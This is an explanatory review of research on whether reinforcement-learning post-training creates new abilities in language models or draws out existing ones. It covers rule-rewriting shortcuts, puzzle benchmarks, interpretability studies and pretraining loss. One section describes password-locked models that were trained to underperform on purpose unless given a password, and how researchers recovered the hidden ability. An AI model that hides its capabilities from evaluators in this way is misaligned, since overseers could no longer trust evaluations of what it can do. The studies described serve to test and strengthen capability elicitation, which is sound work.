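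The researchers trained copies of the same base model with equal amounts of computation, using worked solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations, reinforcement learning, or a mixture of the two. On problems of that length, worked solutions with little or no reinforcement learning did better than training that relied mostly on reinforcement learning. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, a small share of worked solutions followed by a lot of reinforcement learning did best, so reinforcement learning helped the model solve longer problems than its examples covered.

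### New shortcuts in a known grammar

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules, such as one that lets it replace "dff" with "b". Because they know every rule the model learned in pretraining, they can tell whether it later uses a new method or only uses an old one more reliably. In post-training, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter using at most 256 tokens, and it earned a reward only if it ended with the right letter.

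Solutions to the hardest problems don't fit in 256 tokens if the model applies one rule at a time, so it needs shortcuts. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can replace "bae" with "a" in one step. It can also apply two independent rules at once, turning "dffae" into "bc". Neither kind of shortcut appeared in pretraining, and the researchers could check automatically whether each shortcut was valid.

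Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 10 of the 16 problems at the easiest level, one of 16 at the third level and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning on the three easiest levels, the model solved the hardest problems reliably within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts were rare at first, became more common after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered ordinary moves after about 12,500. The model also reused its shortcuts on later problems.

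Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off. It produced plenty of shortcuts, but many were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by what each method does with failed attempts. Suppose n of G attempts at a problem succeed, and some move appears in s of the successes and f of the failures. GRPO's push on that move is proportional to

s/n − f/(G − n),

the share of successes that contain the move minus the share of failures that do. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures, the result is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. GRPO therefore makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and copies the shortcut from the 2 successes. This could also explain why rejection fine-tuning did so badly on nested string functions.

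The experiment shows more clearly than the others that reinforcement learning can produce a method the model had never seen. It is less certain that the model gained the ability to solve the problems, because the 256-token limit is part of what makes them hard. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved some of them one rule at a time. As with a model that moves from trial and error to algebra, whether training added a capability depends on whether "capability" means using the method or reaching the answer.

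Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, to simplify Boolean circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT operations). After reinforcement learning, the model found valid short solutions within 16 attempts, whereas before it had rarely found them in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked with new variables and on a type of problem that had never required them in training.

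### Problems the base model never solved

Partial credit can help when a model fails every attempt and so never earns a pass-or-fail reward. Sun, Cao and colleagues test this in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) with DELTA, a collection of programming tasks. One group of tasks is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen them in pretraining. A typical puzzle asks for a factory that accepts a robot only if its tape contains the sequence blue, red, red, red.

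Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles of this type. With 12,800 failures and no successes, its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve it. Rewarding the model for the share of test cases its program passed helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled with almost no fully correct programs. Partial credit can reward a bad program, since a program that rejects every robot still passes some tests.

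Combining the two rewards worked. After a warm-up with partial credit, the researchers switched to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 more steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its score rose sharply to nearly 100%. A long wait makes sense at such low success rates, because each step used 768 attempts, and a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts earns a reward on only about half of the steps.

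A copy trained first on easier puzzles about matching colour patterns also learned to solve the BRRR type, but a copy that practised comparing binary numbers at a similar level of difficulty did not. On a harder type of puzzle that required adding colours to the front of the tape, even the partial-credit reward produced no complete solutions.

Sun and colleagues see this as the discovery of a strategy the base model could not carry out, but their sample answers support a more modest description. Before training, the model's answer already includes a plan to use a finite-state machine, a standard way to find a pattern by tracking how much of it has appeared so far. Its program then rejects any tape that starts with red, even though BRRR could come later, and leaves out a keyword the language requires. After training, the program returns to the right state when a partial match fails. The model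 already had much of the idea, but it gained a real capability by learning to make a textbook method work in an unfamiliar language.

Sun and colleagues also tested transfer with programs that predict the path of a ball bouncing inside a moving or rotating container. Training on six basic types of scene gave success rates of 70% to 85% on new scenes of the same difficulty, 50% to 75% on slightly harder ones and less than 10% on the hardest. On several combinations absent from training, such as a container that both moves and rotates, success rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. They suggest that code for separate effects is easy to merge, whereas combining mathematical methods often takes a new idea. Success stayed near zero on scenes specially arranged so that the ball's path repeats perfectly.

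DELTA has no control in which the model is trained on correct Manufactoria programs instead of with rewards. Supervised training on a few hundred programs might have taught the same skill, or a handful might have been enough if the model mostly needed to learn the language. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that training with rewards was enough for the model to solve the puzzles, but not how much of the necessary ability it already had.

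### When reinforcement learning added a skill

In these experiments, models learned to solve new problems only when they already had the basics, such as simple Countdown skills or some practice in a story's setting. Yuan and colleagues say they haven't shown that such skills are strictly necessary. With enough exploration, models might learn the basics from a reward too, as DeepMind's game-playing programs did, but the models in these experiments explored far less.

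The model also needs a way to earn its first rewards. The grammar experiment used easier problems for this, Manufactoria used partial credit, and Cai and colleagues' curriculum used a teacher's solutions. These methods can help the model complete what Li and Liu describe as a chain of unlikely steps. The model must also have room to improve, which is why Zhang and colleagues saw no gain in pass@128 on problems that pretraining had covered well.

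Training problems that require the model to combine its skills usually help, but they aren't always necessary. In the ball simulations and in Wang and colleagues' algebras, models combined skills successfully after training on them separately. Whether this works probably depends on how much the model already knows about combining skills, which only the experiments that start from scratch control.

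### Abilities hidden behind a password

The opposite experiment starts with an ability that the researchers know is present. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated the poor code of Pythia-1B, a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the DeepSeek model's coding ability without the password.

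On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because the letter of a four-option answer carries at most 2 bits of information. One programming solution can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. The weak model serves as a rough control. The researchers made it by training Pythia-1B to imitate the strong model's answers, and it still wrote poor code.

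Training also restored performance on problems unlike the examples. Training on one area of maths restored performance in the others, and examples from one task could restore performance on another task that had a different password. But examples from a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to restore performance in the locked subjects. A test that uses examples from only one subject could therefore miss an ability in another.

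The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, which often made mistakes, the locked model ended up performing better than Llama but much worse than it did with the password. Adding more examples didn't close the gap. A low score after fine-tuning on weak examples is therefore poor evidence that the model can't do better. This limitation matters most when testing for abilities that exceed those of the people or models writing the examples.

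Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to recover the abilities with reinforcement learning alone. This restored most of the performance on writing code and explaining errors in code, but worked much less well on maths, where the locked model, imitating Pythia-1B, rarely produced a correct solution to reward. When they locked a model so that it wrote random tokens without the password, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

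The random-token model shows that repeated sampling can miss an ability a model demonstrably has. Without the password, the model would almost certainly fail even in thousands of attempts. The same doubt applies to DELTA. The base model's zero successes in 128 attempts show that it couldn't produce a solution under those conditions, but a few good examples might have revealed that it was close.

### Facts the model is supposed to have forgotten

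Fine-tuning is a less convincing test for facts, because the training examples may teach them. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, a study of unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous or private information from a model. They applied an unlearning method to a set of facts unrelated to one another, such as the years of historical events. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth.

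Knowing when one treaty was signed doesn't help to guess whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If a model gives the right year for the WHO again after being retrained only on the treaty's date, it must still have stored that year after unlearning. The paper's formal definition counts a fact as removed only if the weights carry no information about its answer after unlearning, so that they would look no different on average if the true year had been 1949.

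They tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Each run retrained the model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on another 157. To measure how much knowledge came back, they divided the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% with all three methods, as long as unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge.

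The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80%, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the unlearned model would still have recovered about 83% of the original's advantage over guessing.

The best control used randomly generated birthdays for invented people. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays was trained on some of them, then scored at most 31.2% on questions about the rest, where guessing would score 25%. Some of the difference could be chance, since the test was small and the researchers reported the highest score from several training settings. The control confirms that retraining on one set of facts did little to teach or reveal the others.

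When the researchers taught the model the same birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods left a ratio below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. Those methods either removed the facts or hid them in a way that retraining couldn't reverse. Deeb and Roger warn that a failure to recover facts doesn't prove they are gone, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network. In a harder test, they made sure some birthdays stayed in the weights by changing only other layers during unlearning. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

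Researchers could use this design to study post-training in general. For example, imitation models improved on factual questions after training on short answers from ChatGPT, from which they learned both brevity and facts. Training a model on one set of facts and testing it on an unrelated set would separate these two effects. The design works less well for skills, because practice on one programming problem teaches a model something about the next.

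### How natural the artificial cases are

Password-locked abilities are probably easier to elicit than abilities that ordinary models fail to use. The researchers had trained most of the strong models specifically to do well at the hidden task, which may have made good answers unusually easy to elicit. A lock can also depend simply on whether the password is present, while an ordinary model may fail to use an ability for many reasons that vary with the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern with tiny models that learned to apply sequences of number functions. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that got it later, although the total was still small.

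The birthday results suggest the same weakness. Facts from fine-tuning and facts from pretraining behaved differently under the same test, so an ability that researchers insert at the end of training may be a poor stand-in for one that a model learned from ordinary text. This concern applies to the string functions as well as the password locks. The unlearning experiments on facts from pretraining are closer to natural cases in this respect.

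The tasks used to study new skills are also artificial because they divide cleanly into parts, can be checked automatically and, in most cases, come with an endless supply of problems at every level of difficulty. Someone proving a theorem, by contrast, has to work out which skills are relevant before combining them, and may not have a slightly easier version to practise on. A model trained on the web has also seen something of almost every common subject. Both differences would make reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks look more like elicitation than it does in these experiments.

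The results with Qwen3-4B on Boolean circuits and Manufactoria show that such gains aren't limited to tiny models trained from scratch, though these tasks are still narrow, unfamiliar puzzles. Together, the experiments are strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can never make a new ability available on a practical budget, but they provide only weak evidence about how often it does so in the training of commercial models.

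## What changes inside the network

Anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can also look for new abilities by comparing the network before and after training. Suppose a model checks its arithmetic in every solution after training. It may already have had components that do this but used them in only one solution in twenty, or training may have built them. Test scores could rise by the same amount in either case, but the changes inside the network should look different.

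### Early studies of fine-tuning

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models to count letters in a string. In one setup, pretraining mostly taught the model to count the letter *a*, and fine-tuning then taught it to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, *b* always appeared exactly once more than *a*, so the model could keep counting *a* and add one. The model seems to have done this, because deleting just 5 to 15 neurons made it count *a* again. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small addition a wrapper.

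Models that write children's stories showed a similar pattern. In one model, fine-tuning had cut the share of stories with a plot twist to 12%. Retraining it for 30 steps on stories with twists raised the share to 56%. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also began at 12% but reached only 31%.

These results show that an old ability can survive fine-tuning that seems to remove it, but they are weaker evidence that fine-tuning can't add a new one. The wrapper appeared when the data allowed a shortcut and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was small. But when b was rare in pretraining and the shortcut didn't always work, a model fine-tuned with a larger learning rate learned to count b.

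Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how an ordinary pretrained model, Llama-7B, does a task in which it reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then names the object in one of them. They found a circuit, meaning a group of cooperating components, that did the task as well as the whole model. The circuit consists of 72 attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

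Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%. In the two models fine-tuned this way, the 72 heads in the original circuit alone scored 73% and 72%, which is 88% to 89% of the full score. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened the existing circuit. But the base model already scored 66%, so the original circuit accounts for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points gained. When they searched the fine-tuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones. Fine-tuning doesn't add heads to a network, so the other hundred or so already existed and began contributing to the task. Fine-tuning may have applied an existing ability of these heads to the task or given them a new one.

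### One dictionary for the whole training run

A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that goes with something recognizable, such as the start of a new step in a solution. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a dictionary of features and can approximately rebuild the activations at any moment from only a few of them. If researchers fit one autoencoder to a model before training and another to the model after training, the entries in the two dictionaries won't match, which makes comparison difficult.

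In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a single autoencoder on activations from all 13 saved versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, spanning the start to step 600 of a GRPO run on maths problems. The autoencoder had 12,288 features, of which 32 were active at a time. They measured each feature's change by subtracting its average strength at the start from its average strength at the end.

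Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest change near the output was almost five times the largest change in the early layers. The features that strengthened were mostly active on arithmetic signs, mathematical typesetting marks and breaks between steps. Those that weakened were active on the objects and units in a problem and on connecting text.

To test whether the stronger features caused the higher score, the researchers used steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it writes. They added the strengthened features to the starting model and gave its answers a strict and a lenient score. The strict score counts only correct answers in the form that training had rewarded, while the lenient score counts correct answers in any form. All figures are percentages.

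| Model | Strict score | Lenient score | Answers in the rewarded form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Before training, with steering | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Steering closed slightly more than the whole gap in the strict score, although the paper's abstract puts the share at around 80%. The strict score is roughly the lenient score multiplied by the share of answers in the rewarded form, and by that formula the change in form alone accounts for about 87% of the gain. The lenient score rose by only 3 points, which is four more right answers on the 120 problems that the paper's confidence intervals imply. The model could already do these sums and had mostly learned to give its answers in the rewarded form, much as it might with a format-only reward. It was also an Instruct model, which had already been through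 post-training, so the experiment doesn't show how reinforcement learning changes a base model.

Longer training had a larger effect. Scores had levelled off because the learning rate was decreasing on a fixed schedule. When Du and colleagues restarted from that point and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, the lenient score reached 40.8%, up from 30.0% for the starting model. If this test also had 120 problems, the trained model solved 13 more, which suggests but doesn't prove a real gain in reasoning. The gain also came later than the change in format, and about 86% of the total strengthening of features had happened within the first 50 steps.

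The researchers tested whether reinforcement learning enabled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to solve problems that had been out of reach. They picked 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but that the trained model got right. With 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. This is clear evidence of elicitation, but the problems were never far out of reach, since the base model already solved them in 23.5% of single attempts. The result may not hold for harder problems. In another of their comparisons, putting solved examples in the prompt recovered 97% of the gain from reinforcement learning on GSM8K but only 36% on MATH-500.

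Another result fits less well with the idea that training only switches abilities on. The researchers identified a small set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model cut its lenient GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. But holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the starting model raised accuracy by only 6 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by about 34. These features stay active throughout a solution in the trained model but fade in the starting model. Training may have taught the model to keep an existing computation going, or it may have improved the computation itself.

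The dictionary could also have missed new features. It covers all 13 saved versions of the model, so in principle it can include a feature that appears only late in training. But a feature found in only one or two versions contributes little to the total error that the autoencoder is trained to reduce, and the dictionary leaves about 52% of the variation in activations unexplained. The researchers also took their main measurements at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so a feature used only in the middle of a solution might not have been active yet. They announce a test that uses known artificial features to find out whether reinforcement learning can create new ones, but they report no results.

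### Steering a base model into reasoning

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce a trained reasoning model by steering its base model. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds by their role in a solution, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each kind, they then trained a steering pattern that makes the base model reason in that way.

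Next, the base model wrote solutions to new problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. If both models predicted the same next token, the program kept it. Otherwise, the program used the reasoning model's activations to identify which kind of reasoning should come next, and added the matching pattern to the base model's activations to steer what it wrote.

On MATH500, for example, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1% alone and 81.8% with steering, while Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained from it by reinforcement learning, scored 95.8%. Steering closed 60% of the gap between the two models. The table gives this percentage for all nine pairs of models. The last column covers a separate set of 1,000 competition problems. A negative number means steering lowered the base model's score.

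| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | More competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83 | 95 | 107 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71 | 83 | 88 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 88 | 50 | 49 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94 | 60 | 49 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −3 | 6 | −9 |
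| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3 | 1 | −6 |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 22 | 18 | 15 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 32 | 15 | 13 |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29 | 14 | 16 |

The average recovery is 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 8% for the distilled ones. (The paper gives 11% for distillation, which matches the table only if QwQ-32B is included.) Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use ways of reasoning it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. The three 32-billion-parameter models give the fairest comparison because they share a base model and have similar gaps to close, and their recovery differs greatly. But the researchers acknowledge that recovery may also be low for distilled models because they failed to find good steering patterns for them.

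Small models and easy problems raise the 76% average considerably. For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, steering recovered about 90% of the gap on GSM8K but only about half on the harder tests. Either reinforcement learning added something besides timing on the harder tests, or the steering patterns were too crude to bring out what the base model could do.

The steering patterns could also contain some of what the reasoning model had learned, because the researchers trained them to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next tokens. Ten patterns for Qwen2.5-1.5B have about 15,000 numbers, more than a thousand times as many as the 13 that Morris and colleagues needed for a 15-point gain on GSM8K.

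The reasoning model also supplies information, because it follows every solution and determines each intervention. Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering can't be spelling out the answers, since it affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens in the pairs trained by reinforcement learning. The low percentage isn't enough to rule this out, because in a 500-token solution with 25 interventions, the choice of positions and of one of ten patterns at each could convey more than 200 bits, and a three-digit answer takes only about 10. Still, general patterns such as "check the result" are unlikely to convey particular numbers.

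A more realistic concern is that knowing when to check a result is a large part of being able to solve the problem. In control experiments on two of the pairs, choosing the kind of reasoning at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the trained patterns with random ones made the base model worse than it was alone, so both the patterns and the choices matter. A stricter test would take the timing from a small classifier that reads only the base model's activations. If that worked as well, the base model would have needed much less help than it gets from a fully trained model that processes the same text.

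### How many weights change

A simpler method is to count the weights that training changed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread across nearly all parts of the network. When the researchers repeated two of the reinforcement learning runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost exactly the same models.

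The number of weights that change is a poor measure of how much a model learned. DeepSeek-R1-Zero differed from its base model in 14% of its weights, but the base model has 671 billion of them, so about 94 billion changed. That is more than all the weights in a 70-billion-parameter model, and it may be enough to hold a great deal. The 13-parameter update, by contrast, trained only 13 numbers and used fixed random patterns to spread them across much larger sets of weights.

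The size of the trained update is more informative, and the size needed depends on the starting model. Morris and colleagues also trained models on harder maths problems and averaged each model's scores on six tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training 196 numbers gave 87% of the gain from training the whole network. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, training 196 numbers gave 29% of the gain, and training about 100,000 gave 80%. The base model had more to learn, though some of that may have been how to present its answers.

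Rounding also explains many of the unchanged weights. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number above 0.5 is about 0.5039. If training moves a weight from 0.5 to 0.501, the stored value is still 0.5. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the learning rate to make the changes bigger, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also recounted with a method suited to the format and found that reinforcement learning had left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged in a newer set of models.

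*Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning changes fewer stored weights than supervised fine-tuning, which makes large changes to the output layer. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to write, which fits with the idea that training draws out existing abilities. But which weights change may depend more on the starting model than on the training data or algorithm. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that began from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer they examined, about 58% of the weights changed by either of two runs were typically changed by both, compared with about 43% expected by chance.

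### The search for new features

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked directly for newly formed features using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several models but separately records how strongly each feature figures in each model. They divided a feature's strength in the trained model by its total strength in both models, so 0.5 means the models share it equally and a value near 1 means it is new. They trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same maths problems, one by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning.

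In every comparison, the models shared most of their features. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features with values above 0.8, some close to 1, and lost some of the base model's features. Reinforcement learning produced few new features and lost few old ones. It also gave better results, with the Qwen3 model reaching 77.0% on MATH500 after reinforcement learning and 68.4% after fine-tuning, so the small number of new features can't simply mean that the model had learned less.

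That explanation is harder to rule out in other studies. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that when a model was trained to answer science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of its original circuits than fine-tuning did, but also improved its performance less. Comparing the two methods at equal gains would be fairer.

Shi and colleagues looked for the features that let the models trained on maths do better in other subjects. They chose multiple-choice questions that a base model had got wrong and its copy trained by reinforcement learning had got right. They found 50 features in the Qwen3 model and 16 in the Qwen2.5 model that were consistently more active in the trained copy. Strengthening these features in the base models corrected between 12.5% and 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and test. They take this to mean that the base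 models already had the necessary knowledge.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because the questions were all ones the base model had answered wrong. Its score could only rise, and any disturbance that made it guess randomly among four options would correct about 25% of its answers. Four of the ten reported gains are below that. The larger gains, such as 56% for Qwen2.5-7B on a set of science questions, are more convincing.

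Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for new circuits instead of new features. During supervised fine-tuning, many attention heads joined the circuits for solving maths problems, and most stayed. Under GRPO, only a few joined at a time, and many dropped out as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues call these heads emergent, but as in the box experiment, the heads were already in the network.

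It is also unclear how much these heads matter. Switching off a few of them in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the same kind of change raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. To find the circuits, the researchers also contrasted the typical openings of the two models' answers, so some heads may respond to a reasoning model's writing style.

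Other recent work mostly supports the view that post-training reuses what the model already has. *Select and Improve* attributes the gains in its maths experiments to choosing among reasoning patterns learned in pretraining and improving them, and it reports no new patterns. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several other studies in which post-training strengthened existing components or bypassed them without removing them.

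The new shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues observed are the clearest evidence on the other side, since pretraining had contained no examples of them. But they identified the shortcuts in the text the model wrote, so nobody knows how the network implements them. Their models would be a good test of crosscoders and fixed dictionaries. If these tools detected no new features in a network that had demonstrably learned a new method, finding few new features in an ordinary model would be weak evidence that it had learned nothing new.

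## Pretraining loss compared with measured capability across released models

Outside researchers can't examine the weights of GPT or Claude models before and after training, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep them secret. But in November and December 2026, both companies published figures showing how well the base models behind their products predict text. If two base models predict text equally well but one of the finished products is much more capable, something after pretraining probably caused the difference.

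### Measuring prediction

Pretraining loss is a base model's average error in predicting text that it hasn't trained on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Averaging over all N tokens in a test text gives the loss:

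L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | the text before it).

If the next token is "chocolate" and the model gives it a probability of 50%, the loss on that token is 0.69. At 10% the loss is 2.30, and at 100% it is zero. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity (e^loss) of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p. A million tokens take up about 179 kilobytes at a loss of 0.99 nats per token and about 137 kilobytes at a loss of 0.76.

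Losses from different models are comparable only if the models divide text into tokens the same way. Suppose two models make the same total error of 1,000 on a text, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25, although they predict the text equally well. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead gives both models the same loss.

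Some evidence suggests that loss is a good guide to what a base model can do. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained base models of different sizes on different amounts of data and found that models with the same loss did about equally well on other tests. Their models shared a data source, a tokenizer and an architecture, unlike models from different companies.

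### Measuring capability

A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The best known comes from the research organization Epoch AI. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a simple version, a model of capability C has an expected score of

σ(a × (C − D))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a is how sharply scores rise with capability and σ is the function that reward models use. If a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 130 and 27% on one of difficulty 150. The statistician fits all the capabilities and difficulties together, much as Chatbot Arena fits the strengths of models from their contests. Two models can therefore get comparable scores without having taken the same tests, as long as other models link those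 tests.

Anthropic has its own version, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to the notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. The units also depend on the statistical model, so a rise from 130 to 140 isn't necessarily the same improvement as one from 140 to 150.

An index score describes the finished product, so it depends on reliability, answer format, practice and thinking time as well as on pretraining.

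### The case for loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the methods of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of text. This is close to the claim that post-training elicits capability a model already has. As evidence, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of the company's own source code. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), an article on the German news site KIberblick, lists these losses with the abilities Pachocki associates with each level.

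| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful written reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Large advances in computer security and maths |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open problems in maths |

Pachocki reports that when OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research from 2027, so he proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. He prefers loss to benchmarks because models soon reach the top of any benchmark, while loss has remained usable for years.

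The table is weak evidence that pretraining produced the abilities. OpenAI also changed its post-training between these models, so the table would look much the same if reinforcement learning had produced most of them. OpenAI would have to give an old and a new base model the same post-training and compare the results to show that pretraining was responsible.

Pachocki concedes several weaknesses of loss as a measure. Each company measures it on its own data, and the number doesn't show what a model can do. He expects abilities that change the field at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know which ones. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Written reasoning also makes models far more capable without lowering the loss.

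Nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some tokens are unpredictable for any model, such as a name that a programmer chose arbitrarily. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removes almost half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss is 0.6, but only about a quarter if it is 0.3.

### A flat stretch and a sudden drop

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

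During the slow period, OpenAI's products improved greatly. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss despite appearing almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the blog attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the move to reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model, so 18 months of gains came from later training alone.

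Gains in index scores didn't slow when gains in loss did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. The timing is only approximate, since OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model until September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The best scores also came from several companies, and SemiAnalysis says that Google, Anthropic and xAI gained a good deal from larger pretraining runs.

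Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact. Newer models train more heavily on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. OpenAI also admits that its test set is small. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that these problems explain the curve, but notes that GPT-4o introduced a new tokenizer, which the published figures may not correct for.

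The change of tokenizer could matter a great deal for the flat stretch in loss. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 is equivalent to 0.859 on GPT-4's scale. Pretraining would then have improved noticeably between the two models, and later training would account for a smaller share of the progress than it appears to. Comparing models with the same tokenizer avoids this problem.

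### Kaplan's comparison at equal loss

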